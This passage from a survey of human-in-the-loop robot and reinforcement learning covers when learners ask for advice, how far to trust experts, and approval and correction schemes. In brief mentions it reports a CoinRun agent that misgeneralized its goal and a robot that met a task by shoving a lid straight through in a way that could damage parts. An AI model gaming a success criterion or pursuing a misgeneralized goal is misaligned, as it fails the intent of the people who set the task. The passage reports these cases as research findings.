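Each version had only one training run, so part of the gap could be luck. The reference policy alone, taken from another run, reached 65%, higher than the version that the penalty pulled towards it. This may also be chance, since the figure comes from 20 attempts, but a compromise between two good movements can be worse than either. For example, if an arm can pass a cable to the left or right of a post, steering between the two routes hits the post.

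The result is consistent with the Res-HIL test, in which removing imitation reduced success to 20%. Without imitation, Res-HIL loses its most direct source of guidance from the operator. ReF-HIL still has the fence and the reference values, so a further penalty for deviating from the reference action adds little guidance and makes improvement harder.

### Why HIL-SERL's results differ so much

HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial of its developers' tests, but its success rate never exceeded 17% in the ReF-HIL comparison. In the Res-HIL tests, it reached 100% and 94% on two versions of the peg task, 84% on inserting a lid, and 0% on two versions of a cable task.

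Training time is probably one of the main reasons. Res-HIL allowed 20 minutes for the easy peg and 45 for everything else, while every task in HIL-SERL's own tests took at least an hour. On the harder peg, HIL-SERL had reached only 30% after 10 minutes, compared with 94% by the end. The ReF-HIL tests were probably also short by that standard. ReF-HIL reached 90% on plug insertion after about 41 minutes, whereas the HIL-SERL paper reports 2.5 hours of training on a similar USB task.

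The tasks also differed. In the Res-HIL cable task, the robot had to pass a cable around an obstacle before inserting its end, and a learner rewarded only for completing both parts may rarely receive a reward. In one version, the cameras could not see the obstacle. HIL-SERL divided its longest assemblies into separately trained parts and joined them with scripted movements. It did learn the timing belt task, which is long and difficult, as a whole, but this took 6 hours.

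HIL-SERL's score on the lid task depends on how success is defined. The researchers wanted the robot to insert one edge before the other, but it sometimes pushed the lid straight through the opening. If those attempts counted, the score would be 100%. This method was faster but could damage the parts. An imitator would be less likely to discover it, because nobody had demonstrated it.

The rival teams also ran HIL-SERL on their own robots, with different cameras and operators. The operators' habits may matter as much as the equipment. ReF-HIL is designed to learn from takeovers that continue until the task is complete, but HIL-SERL's developers advise against using such takeovers persistently. If the operators intervened this way with both systems, they may have made HIL-SERL's estimates less accurate.

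HG-DAgger did better than HIL-SERL on all five tasks in the ReF-HIL comparison but worse on every task in the HIL-SERL paper's comparison. An imitator can use a correction immediately, while a reward-driven learner needs enough successes to work out which actions led to them. With less than an hour of training on the robot, HG-DAgger's faster start may matter more than HIL-SERL's ability to improve on its teacher. None of the three teams varied the training time enough to show how much HIL-SERL needs to overtake HG-DAgger.

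## When to ask for advice and how far to trust it

Most of the robot systems above rely on an operator who watches the arm and decides when to step in. If the learner asks for help instead, the operator can do other work in the meantime, but the learner has to judge when a question is worth the operator's time. Asking pays when

expected reward if the expert chooses − expected reward if the learner chooses > cost of asking

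Suppose an expert picks a grip that works 85% of the time, the learner's own choice works 60% of the time, and an interruption is as bad as losing 0.1 of a success. Asking then gives a net gain of 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 successes. Once the learner reaches 80% by itself, asking gives a net loss of 0.05.

This counts only the current plug. If the answer also raises the learner's success rate from 60% to 85% on the next 50 plugs of that shape, it adds another 12.5 successes on average. Early questions can therefore be worth far more than their effect on the current plug.

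The learner can't calculate the value of asking exactly, because it doesn't know how good the expert's choice would be and has only a rough idea of how good its own is. Practical methods use a substitute, such as the learner's uncertainty or a stall in its progress. They fail when the substitute is high but the value of asking is low, or vice versa.

### Entropy as a sign of doubt

In the bandit study, the learner of Seraj and colleagues asks when the entropy of its policy exceeds a threshold. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

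H(π) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

The sum runs over all actions, and the result is 0 when the policy always picks the same action. The table applies the formula to three invented policies. The last column shows how much reward a perfect expert would add, before subtracting any penalty for asking, if a correct action earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

| Policy | Entropy | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
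| 50% on each of two correct grips | 0.69 | 0 |
| 99% on a wrong grip, 1% on the correct one | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 90% on the only correct tag, the rest spread evenly over 99 others | 0.78 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the learner would ask for advice in the first and third cases, where it has little or nothing to gain, but not in the second, where it is almost certain to fail.

The third policy has a higher entropy than an even split between two grips because many tiny probabilities add up. The highest possible entropy also rises with the number of actions, from 1.39 for four grips to 6.9 for the 983 labels of the Delicious dataset, so each problem needs its own threshold. Seraj and colleagues found theirs by trial and error. This uses no human attention when the expert is simulated, but with a real expert, every trial run would use some of the attention the threshold is supposed to save.

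Entropy also doesn't reflect the stakes. A policy split between two grips has the same entropy whether the worse one scratches the plug or breaks it. Su and colleagues used the gap between an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the reward as their trigger. This gap does reflect the stakes, but like entropy, it doesn't reflect the expert's accuracy.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes a real case of misplaced confidence. An agent learned to play CoinRun, a platform game, on levels where the coin was always at the far right wall. The researchers then moved the coin and let the agent ask an expert agent for an action when unsure. In one version, it asked when the probability it gave its most likely action fell below the 20th percentile of such probabilities on the original levels.

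The agent mostly asked for help at the far wall, where the coin had been during training. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's new position was what differed from training. It had apparently learned to run to the right rather than to collect coins, so passing one did not make it uncertain. Asking for help still improved its performance, even when it asked very rarely, perhaps because the expert could lead it back to the coin. In a task where the agent cannot turn back, asking after the mistake would help much less.

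### Spending a limited amount of advice

If the number of pieces of advice is fixed in advance, the cost of each one is the loss of a better opportunity later. Torrey and Taylor formulated this problem in 2013 for a teacher that watches a student and can step in only so many times. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019), in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe two of their rules. Early advising spends the whole budget on the first situations the student meets. Importance advising saves it for situations in which

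max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

exceeds a threshold, where Q is the teacher's estimate of each action's value. For a robot arm moving through open air, the best movement might be worth 5 and the worst 4.8, so the teacher stays out of it. Just above the socket, the values might be 10 and 2, and the teacher advises.

This rule accounts for the stakes, but it compares the best action with the worst one rather than with the one the student would have taken. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and −50. The gap is 60, so the rule treats the situation as critical. But a student that has already learned to avoid the third action gains at most 0.1 from the advice.

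A third rule, mistake correcting, applies the same test but advises only if the student is about to choose wrongly, which avoids using up advice on a student that already has the right answer. In the example, though, the teacher would still advise a student that had picked the movement worth 9.9. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) raises the more practical objection that the student has to announce its action beforehand. A person playing a fast game with a hint system couldn't do that.

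Fachantidis and colleagues also point out that the teacher's values are correct only if the student goes on to behave as the teacher would. Suppose a narrow route is worth 10 to a teacher who can steer through it, and a wide route is worth 6. A beginner sent down the narrow route might crash and earn 2. The teacher would do better to recommend the wide route, which is worth 6 to both of them. The problem is worst early in training, when the student most needs advice and behaves least like the teacher. In their Pac-Man experiments, the variation in a teacher's scores relative to its average mattered in choosing an adviser, so the highest-scoring player is not necessarily the best one.

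A teacher can also learn when to advise. In an earlier method by Zimmer, described by Fachantidis and colleagues, the teacher is itself a reinforcement learner that chooses whether to advise. Its inputs are the student's situation and intended action, the remaining advice budget and the number of the training episode, and it receives extra reward when the student reaches its goal quickly. Fachantidis and colleagues developed a version that learns faster and can work without the intended action. In both versions, the student's behaviour changes as it learns, so a rule for when to advise that works early in training may fail later.

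### When the student asks

If the student decides when to ask for advice, the teacher doesn't have to watch it. The student also has direct access to its own uncertainty. In a small problem, it can count how often it has been in each situation and ask for advice in those it has rarely seen. With camera images, no two situations are identical, so İlhan and colleagues use random network distillation instead of counting.

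The student has two neural networks that turn a situation into a list of numbers. The first has random settings that never change. The second learns to reproduce the first one's output on the situations the student trains on. Its remaining error is small for familiar situations and large for new ones, so the student asks for advice when the error is above a threshold. In the 2019 experiments, three agents had to cover three landmarks on a 10 × 10 grid, and each could be a student or a teacher. An agent that received a request answered only if its own error was low enough to indicate that it knew the situation well. If several agents answered, the student followed the majority.

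Unfamiliarity is a better guide than entropy to the value of asking, because a policy can be 99% sure in a situation it has never met. But a student can be familiar with a situation and still act poorly in it. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, consider a teacher who arrives after the student has seen most situations many times and settled into mediocre habits. The error that the student uses to measure unfamiliarity is then low everywhere, so it never asks. The same can happen to a student that relies on uncertainty, since a learner also becomes confident in a mediocre policy.

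Their solution is to train the second network only on situations in which the student received advice. The error then measures how new the teacher's help would be, regardless of how much the student has practised alone. In a grid world and a set of simplified Atari games, this method performed about as well as the best existing ones under ordinary conditions and significantly better where those were likely to fail. However, it does not measure whether the teacher's advice would improve on the student's own choice, so a student that had mastered the task alone would ask just as often as one with bad habits.

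All these rules need a threshold, and the right value depends on the task and on how far the student has progressed. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*, object that tuning it takes trial runs on the same task the student needs help with. Their student instead trains a separate network to imitate the advice it has received so far, and measures how uncertain that network is about each stored example. It sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the uncertainty on the examples the network gets right. For example, if the percentile is 90 and 90% of these examples have an uncertainty below 0.08, the threshold is 0.08.

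Above the threshold, the student asks for advice. Below it, the student can take the action that the network predicts the teacher would recommend. This reuses old advice without using more of the budget. The student does this less often as training continues, so that it can surpass the teacher. In five Atari games, this approach matched or outperformed its main competitors. But reuse also multiplies the teacher's mistakes, because one wrong recommendation can determine the student's action in every similar situation.

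### Asking when progress stalls

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) presents SPARQ, a method in which the learner decides when to ask for advice based on its performance rather than its confidence. The learner asks when its performance drops by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps, provided it has some of its budget left and has waited for a while since its last question.

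The SPARQ experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program as the expert. The table shows the results after 50,000 training steps.

| Rule for asking | Success | Budget used | Return after deducting the cost of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

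SPARQ and a learner that asked at random each used half as many questions as a learner that always asked, but the random learner's return was slightly higher than SPARQ's. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which a question is about equally useful at any time. They see SPARQ's advantage in its steady rate of questions, which would tire a person less than sudden bursts.

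The figures suggest that the task was almost too short to test when to ask for help. The learner that asked at every step needed only 1.33 questions per success, so an attempt must have lasted little more than one step on average. The results show that some help is much better than none, but they don't show that a lack of progress is a good reason to ask.

The rule also triggers needless questions at the end of training, because a learner that succeeds every time can't improve any further and so meets the condition for asking. Muraleedharan and Anamika allowed these questions in their experiment and suggest stopping them once the success rate has stayed above a certain level.

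### Learning what help is worth

A learner could also estimate the value of asking directly from experience. UniIntervene++, a robot system that Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *UniIntervene++*, comes closest to this. A scheduler repeatedly hands the arm to one of three controllers. The first is the policy that is learning the task. The second steers the gripper back towards the path of a successful demonstration, and the third is a program that plans the task from ready-made movements such as opening the gripper. After each turn, the scheduler receives

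task reward during the turn − fee for using a helper − charge for the time taken

The scheduler uses Q-learning to estimate each controller's value in the current situation and picks the highest. For example, suppose the policy would earn a reward of 0.6 by itself and 0.8 with a helper, and the penalty for using the helper is 0.1. The helper's value is then 0.7, so the scheduler picks the helper. Once the policy can earn 0.75 by itself, the scheduler leaves it in control.

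A scheduler that always picks a reliable helper gets no evidence that the policy has improved, so the system sets aside periods in which the policy has to act alone. The policy passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row lengthen the next period, and straying too far or a safety stop shortens it.

On five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, UniIntervene++ succeeded in 89.67% of attempts on average, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL. A person controlled the arm for 0.77% of training steps under UniIntervene++, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL. On the ring-transfer task, the policy's share of control rose from about 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from 0% to 88%.

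The arm still needed about as much help when human control dropped. Some form of assistance controlled it for 56.04% of all steps, about the same share as the HIL-SERL operator, but nearly all of it came from the two automatic helpers. People still contributed their expertise beforehand, through the demonstrations and the task program. Human takeover remains a separate safety measure that the operator triggers, not the scheduler.

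Lin and colleagues also replaced the scheduler's decisions with random ones, in fixed proportions. Success fell from 88.33% to 75% on the ring and from 85% to 80% on the towel. If each figure comes from 60 attempts, as in the main tests, these are drops of eight and three successes. Without the task program, success fell to zero on both tasks. In these tests, having a capable helper mattered far more than calling it at the right moment. This agrees with the SPARQ experiment, where random questions also performed well.

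### Advice as votes

However well a learner times its questions, some answers will be wrong. A learner that doesn't have to obey can weigh the answer against what it already knows. In policy shaping, a method that Griffith and colleagues proposed in 2013, the expert approves or disapproves of actions, and the learner counts the judgements. With Δ for the approvals minus the disapprovals of an action in one situation, and C for the expert's consistency, meaning the probability that any one judgement is right, the probability that the action is good is

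C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the action was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand. An expert with C = 0.8 is four times as likely to approve of a good action as of a bad one, so each net approval multiplies the odds that the action is good by four. Two net approvals give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. At C = 0.5, the probability stays at 0.5 however many judgements arrive. At C = 0.2, two net approvals reduce it to 0.06, because the learner treats this expert as usually wrong.

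The learner then multiplies these probabilities by those of its own policy and rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose its own policy would push with a probability of 0.7 and shift with 0.3. The expert, with C = 0.8, has disapproved of the push once and approved of the shift twice. The products are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.28, so the learner now shifts about two-thirds of the time. If its own policy had given the push a probability of 0.99, it would still push about 95% of the time.

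The formula assumes that the expert's mistakes are independent, but an expert who misunderstands a situation will probably repeat the mistake whenever it comes up. Five wrong approvals at C = 0.8 produce odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of a bad action, although they contain hardly more information than one. The learner also has to know C. If it assumes 0.8 and the true figure is 0.6, then after two approvals it will put the probability that the action is good at 94%, when the approvals justify only 69%.

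How far a learner trusts advice also affects when it should ask for it. Suppose there are two actions, one of them right, and the expert is right 80% of the time, independently of the learner. If the learner is 90% sure of its choice and the expert disagrees, the learner is still right with probability 0.69 and should keep its choice. Asking therefore has no immediate value, because neither answer would change what the learner does. If the learner is only 60% sure and the expert disagrees, the expert is right with probability 0.73, so the learner should switch.

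### Advice as evidence about the situation

Sometimes the expert recommends a different action because they can see something the learner cannot, such as whether a plug is fully in. The learner can then use the recommendation to work out the situation and choose its own action.

Suppose the learner thinks the plug is equally likely to be fully in or not. It expects the operator to say "push" 90% of the time if the plug is not fully in and 10% of the time if it is. When the operator says "push", the learner's probability that the plug is not fully in rises from 50% to 90%. If the learner knows a better response than a plain push, such as a push with a slight twist, it can use that instead. It can also remember this inference and act on it in later steps, whereas a learner that only obeys has to wait for the next instruction.

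To do this, the learner needs a model of how the operator's advice depends on the situation. If the operator says "push" out of habit, wherever the plug is, the learner will draw a confident but baseless conclusion. The learner also has to list the possible situations in advance, which is easy for a plug that is either in or not in and much harder for a towel.

### Trust that varies by situation and direction

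A single figure for the expert's accuracy is too crude for robot movements, because an operator may be precise when lining up a plug and careless when moving it through the air. SiLRI, a 2025 method that also appeared in the ReF-HIL comparison, adjusts how strongly the robot imitates its operator in each situation. According to *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), SiLRI learns a model of the operator's behaviour and uses that model's uncertainty to set the strength. The robot stays close to the corrections where the operator is consistent and follows the reward more freely elsewhere.

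BEE goes further and lets trust vary with the direction of movement. The robot starts with a policy from a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. When the operator corrects a movement, the system stores both the original proposal and the correction. From these pairs, a second model learns to predict how a person would correct a given proposal, and how much such corrections vary in each dimension of the movement. Training then keeps the policy close to the predicted correction by limiting

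ρ = average over all dimensions of (policy's action − predicted correction)² / variance

Suppose a movement has only two dimensions and corrections vary with a standard deviation of 1 mm sideways and 3 mm in height. With a limit of 0.3, the value used for one of the tasks, the policy may depart from the predicted correction by about 0.8 mm sideways or 2.3 mm in height. A large enough expected reward can still outweigh the limit, because the system gives the limit a weight that grows in situations where the policy exceeds it and shrinks elsewhere.

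Zhao and colleagues checked whether people's corrections differ in this way. When operators corrected a robot plugging in a phone charger, the spread of their corrections was about three times as large in the arm's most variable joint as in its most consistent one. The predicted spread followed the same pattern.

BEE achieved an average success rate of 91.2% over three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% for RLT, a related method that trains directly on the corrections. SiLRI failed completely on the two tasks it was tested on, but this is weak evidence about how far to trust advice, because SiLRI had to learn from scratch in at most 90 attempts, while BEE began with a trained policy. The fairest comparison is between BEE and a version of it with a single limit per situation. The two had the same success rate on phone charging, but the simpler version did far worse at hanging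 up a snack packet, a task on which the original policy never succeeded.

A test with DAgger shows why the robot shouldn't copy every correction. The original policy plugged in the charger in 90% of attempts. After it learned to imitate the operator's corrections, it succeeded in 63.3%.

However, BEE measures how consistent people are, not whether they are right. An operator who always aims 2 mm too far left, perhaps because of the camera angle, produces very consistent corrections, so the system would hold the policy tightly to the wrong position. Policy shaping has the same weakness when an expert repeats a mistake. The robot can discover such an error only through the reward, and only if it is free to move away from the correction. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of spread are also less reliable in situations with few corrections.

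### A guarantee where mistakes are permanent

None of these methods guarantees that the learner will ask before it does something irreversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves such a guarantee under certain conditions. In its model, the learner sees a situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who names an action for it to carry out. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the aim is to maximise the product of these probabilities over all rounds.

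Regret here means the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the learner's. Each chance is a product of per-round chances, which makes the problem much harder than the bandit problems above. A learner that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, so a falling average loss is not enough and the total risk has to approach zero. The learner never sees the probabilities, so the mentor's answers are its only source of information.

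Plaut and colleagues first show that no method can succeed in general. They divide the situations into many sections and let the right action in each be independent of the others. A learner that rarely asks its mentor for advice gets none for most sections, so it has to guess there and is often wrong. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, but there are so many that catastrophe becomes almost certain over a long run, even if the mentor never makes a mistake.

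The guarantee therefore needs assumptions:

- What is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the learner copies the mentor's action from a situation at distance d, the added risk is at most L × d for some constant L.
- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a family that the learner knows, and the family is simple enough to learn from examples. A rule such as "push if the plug is less than x mm from the centre" qualifies, provided that the situations don't cluster too heavily in any narrow range.
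- The mentor answers every question before the learner acts.

The learner keeps a weight for each policy in the family and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. In each round, it draws a policy according to these weights. It asks the mentor in a small random share of rounds to keep the weights accurate. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action that the drawn policy picks. This second rule can make the learner ask even when it is confident, which a rule based on entropy would not do.

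The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the distance rule limits how much risk each mistake adds. For example, suppose a single number, such as the plug's distance from the centre, describes the situation. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, over a million rounds the learner makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.0001 × L, for a total of at most about 0.01 × L. It asks for advice in about a tenth of the rounds.

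The guarantee weakens quickly as more numbers are needed to describe a situation. The next table is calculated from the paper's formulas for a million rounds and L = 1. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows the trend but not the risk in a real application.

| Numbers needed to describe the situation | Share of rounds with a question | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.06 |
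| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |

When ten numbers describe each situation, the learner asks for advice most of the time, and the upper bound on its risk is still too high to be useful. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, so a real robot would first need a much shorter description of what it sees, in which similar situations call for similar actions.

The guarantee also only compares the learner with its mentor. If each mistake were fatal, a mentor who is right 80% of the time, like the experts in the earlier examples, would cause a catastrophe within a few rounds, and the learner would only match that record. Plaut and colleagues argue that applications with such high stakes need a mentor who is almost always safe, and may be better avoided if there isn't one.

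This model covers safety alone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to MDPs in which the learner must also earn reward and is never reset. In one example, the learner must choose between two unknown actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Exploration doesn't help, because the learner can't recover from trying the wrong action even once, but asking the mentor a single question does. Under similar assumptions, the paper proves that the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. Earlier guarantees of this kind required a finite number of situations, so that a learner could eventually ask about every one.

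Both proofs assume that the agent gets the mentor's answer before it acts, so a robot arm would have to stop while it waits, and stopping would have to be safe.

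## Where a person can control the actions directly

Direct control requires an agent that can wait safely for an answer. The person must also be able to intervene before an action takes effect, understand the action, know a better one, and have few enough decisions to attend to. Many applications meet only some of these conditions, and the missing ones largely determine which kind of feedback is useful.

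### What direct control requires

To control an action directly, a person needs access to it before it takes effect. The machine's software can hold each command until the person releases it, or let the person override it. Without either, the person can only comment on what has already happened. For example, a supervisor who reads a log of the previous day's orders cannot change them, though the supervisor's comments may improve later orders.

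The person also needs enough time to respond, which means that

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + delay in the connection

must be shorter than the time until the action does harm. Suppose a robot is moving at 1 metre per second towards a glass door 2 metres away. An operator who takes 0.5 seconds to notice, 0.5 to decide and 0.3 to move the joystick has 0.7 seconds to spare. If the video link adds a delay of 1 second, the robot hits the door.

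A slow response can also mislead the learner. At ten commands a second, the operator's 1.3-second response time spans 13 commands. A system such as ReF-HIL, which lowers the value of up to ten steps before a takeover, could then penalise ten harmless steps and miss the one that caused the problem.

The action has to be something a person can understand and express. A person can use a joystick to express "slower and to the left", but nobody can usefully correct the individual forces in a robot's motors. People who don't understand an action can only approve it blindly, and people who understand it but can't enter a better one can only stop it.

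If people recognise a bad result but don't know a good action, stopping the action is also all they can do. Stopping it may help very little. If two of ten actions are good, a machine that picks at random succeeds 20% of the time. After someone blocks a bad pick, the machine's next random pick from the other nine succeeds 22% of the time.

Finally, there must be few enough decisions for a person to check each one. Someone who needs 20 seconds to check an action can check 180 an hour. If there are more, they have to skip some or approve them without looking, and they no longer control those actions. Rare mistakes are just as hard to guard against, as the estimate of 110 days of watching a careful Pong agent showed. One way to reduce the number of decisions is to make a single decision that covers many actions, such as a ban.

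The table applies these conditions to seven cases.

| Case | Who carries out the action | Main limit on control | Feedback that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm or mobile robot steered by hand | The robot, under the operator's command | Time to respond | Takeover |
| Car with a safety driver | The car, or the driver after taking over | Time and attention | Takeover |
| Driverless taxi with remote staff | The taxi | The taxi can decline | Advice it may refuse |
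| Treatment that a clinician must sign | Medical staff or the patient | Knowing a better treatment | Approval, or a binding recommendation |
| Tutoring system with a teacher | The program sets the exercise and the pupil does it | Number of decisions | Recommended set |
| Recommender with an editor | The program shows the item | Number of decisions | Bans and changed rewards |
| Software agent with a user | The agent's software | Number of decisions | Blocking and corrections |

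### Robots, cars and taxis

A robot that a person can steer comes closest to meeting all the conditions. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot with a person at a joystick. The wheeled robot learned to move along a corridor without hitting obstacles or people, and both robots learned to follow a person at a distance. They note that these tasks suit their method because a human can do them through the controls. The learner sets only a forward speed and a turning speed, and the robot's controller converts these into motor forces.

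In PVP4Real, the robot issues a command every 0.2 seconds while an operator watches and takes over when necessary. The method uses no task reward. It trains the robot to assign a value of +1 to the operator's action and −1 to the action the operator interrupted, and it spreads these values to earlier steps with a rule like Q-learning's. The robot also learns by imitating the operator directly.

Training took 2,000 steps, or about 7 minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes. The wheeled robot then avoided stationary obstacles in 85% of attempts and made emergency stops correctly in all of them. A robot that had only imitated about the same amount of human driving succeeded in 50% and 60% of attempts, respectively. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, but the pattern was similar across most of the tests. The results support having a person take over during training rather than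 only record demonstrations, though Peng and colleagues did not test whether an operator with a penalty button would have done as well.

They also ran a driving simulation in which a program played the expert and took over whenever its own policy gave the learner's proposed action a probability below 5%. The program judged every action before it took effect, which no safety driver can do. At 30 metres per second, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond travels 45 metres before doing anything. Takeover therefore works better for mistakes that build up slowly, such as drifting out of a lane, than for a sudden swerve. It also requires sustained attention. If the car needs help once every 1,000 kilometres, a driver travelling at 100 kilometres an hour has to stay alert for ten hours between interventions.

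A remote worker can help a driverless taxi without controlling it directly. Suppose a taxi has stopped behind a parked van. The worker cannot make the taxi move, but can look at its camera images and draw a path around the van. The taxi checks the path against its own sensor readings, which may show a danger that the worker's delayed video does not, and rejects the path if a cyclist is coming. Because the taxi has already stopped, there is time to get a recommendation. The recommended path can help the passengers get past the van immediately, which changing the taxi's reward would not do.

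The option to decline complicates learning, because the taxi sees only how accepted paths turn out. Suppose 80 of 100 suggested paths are good, and the taxi declines 5 good ones and 15 bad ones. Of the 80 it accepts, 75 are good, so a system that judges the staff by accepted paths will estimate their accuracy at 94% when it is 80%. It would then trust the staff too much if it began to accept more of their advice.

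### Treatments, exercises and articles

When a program proposes a treatment and a clinician must sign the order, the clinician can approve the proposal, refuse it or order something else, and usually has time to think. Ordering something else works like a takeover and requires knowing a better treatment, so a clinician who sees that a drug is failing but doesn't know what would work can only refuse.

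Clinicians may also have information that the program lacks. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* gives the example of a doctor's conversations with patients, which contain relevant details that are hard to put into numbers. Such information makes the clinician's control valuable, but actions based on it can mislead the learner. If a doctor reduces a dose from 5 mg to 3 mg because a patient mentioned feeling dizzy, and the program has no record of the remark, it may learn to recommend 3 mg to everyone with similar test results.

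A signed prescription also doesn't guarantee that the patient takes the drug. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites the World Health Organization's observation that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50%. Suppose a drug helps 60% of those who take it, and 20% recover without it. If half the patients don't take it, a learner that records only prescriptions will estimate the drug's success rate at 40%. The clinician controls only the prescription, so the learner also needs to know whether the patient took the drug.

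If 30 pupils each do 20 exercises in a lesson, a tutoring program makes 600 choices, too many for a teacher to approve one by one. The teacher can instead list suitable exercises beforehand, and the program then picks from the list for each pupil. This also suits what teachers know, since they can often tell which topics a pupil is ready for without knowing which of 50 exercises would teach the most. Earlier simulations showed that such a list speeds up learning only if it includes the best exercises.

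A news recommender's action is to show an article, and the user's click is part of its reward. An editor can't make anyone click, but can still control the recommender's actions directly, because removing an article from the catalogue prevents the recommender from showing it.

However, an editor may find every crime story acceptable but want fewer of them. Banning a single article does not achieve this, but slightly reducing the reward for each crime story might. The editor can use both methods if the program's owner gives them access to the reward.

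### Approving a software agent's commands

Some software agents ask their user before they run a command. The user can approve, deny or edit the command, and the agent's software then follows that decision. Since the agent waits, access and time are not a problem. But the user has to understand each command, and there may be hundreds in a day.

By itself, approval only permits the action and teaches the agent nothing. What happens afterwards depends on where the system puts the user's answer:

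- A permission list. If the user chooses "always allow", the software stops asking about that kind of command. The agent's policy stays the same.
- The current session. If the agent is a language model and the denial becomes part of its input, it can propose something else. It loses this information when the session ends, unless the system saves it.
- Training data. The agent's policy changes only if the developer collects the answers and trains on them.

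For training, an edit is the most informative answer. If the agent proposes to delete a folder and the user changes this to deleting only the temporary files in it, the system gets both a rejected action and a better one, whereas a denial only rules out one command. A robot operator's correction provides the same kind of pair.

An approval may provide very little information, particularly if the user has stopped reading carefully. Suppose 90% of the agent's commands are good, and the user approves 95% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. An approval then raises the probability that a command is good from 90% to only 93%, while a denial lowers it to 53%. A developer who treats every approval as proof of a good action would be training the agent partly on approvals that the user gave without reading carefully.

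### Corrections after the event

Seraj and colleagues propose recommending actions where the expert can control them and changing the rewards where the expert cannot. The taxi example shows that a recommendation can help even when the expert cannot control the actions. An expert who arrives too late to give advice can still name the action the learner should have taken.

DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, is the standard method of this kind. It works as follows:

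1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains a first policy to imitate the demonstrations.
2. The learner acts, and the system records the situations it reaches. In early rounds, the expert's policy may choose some of the actions.
3. The expert names the right action for each recorded situation.
4. The system adds these labels to all the earlier data and retrains the policy. It then returns to step 2.

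The expert's labels in step 3 don't have to be carried out when they are given, so the expert doesn't need to control the learner's actions. The labels can still greatly reduce later mistakes. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake in 1% of familiar situations and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. In a task of 100 steps, it will get about 37 steps wrong on average. If the labels teach it to recover immediately, that number falls to about 1.

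DAgger still needs an expert who knows a good action and can express it, and it needs a great deal of labelling. The learner's mistakes also have real effects during data collection. Kelly and colleagues' objection, that people label badly when the machine doesn't respond to them, applies to labels given as the machine moves, whereas an expert who reviews a recording can pause it and think.

*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes ICoPro, a method that reduces the labelling by combining corrections with rewards. The learner acts for a while, then shows a person short stretches of what it did. The person can pick a step in each stretch and name a better action, or make no correction if nothing was wrong. In the experiments, people or programs labelled at most 1% of the steps.

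The learner first trains on the corrections, using a penalty for each corrected situation of

max [Q(s, a) + margin] − Q(s, a_L)

where a_L is the action the person named. The maximum covers all actions, and the margin is 0 for a_L itself. Suppose the learner values a push at 5, a shift at 4.5 and a rotation at 2, and the person names the shift. With a margin of 1, the penalty is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. Training reduces it to zero by changing the values until the shift leads every other action by at least 1.

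The learner then trains on the rewards, which spreads the effect of the corrections to earlier steps. The penalty still applies, so that this training doesn't undo the corrections. For unlabelled situations, ICoPro also treats the actions that a recent copy of the learner rates highest as if a person had recommended them, which keeps the policy from changing too abruptly.

The table shows game scores with the larger of two labelling budgets. A program trained on the game provided the labels. The "corrections only" column gives scores for the better of two methods that imitated the labels.

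| Game | Labeller | Rewards only | Corrections only | ICoPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 |
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |
| Frostbite | 5,648 | 2,766 | 3,410 | 4,818 |
| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 |

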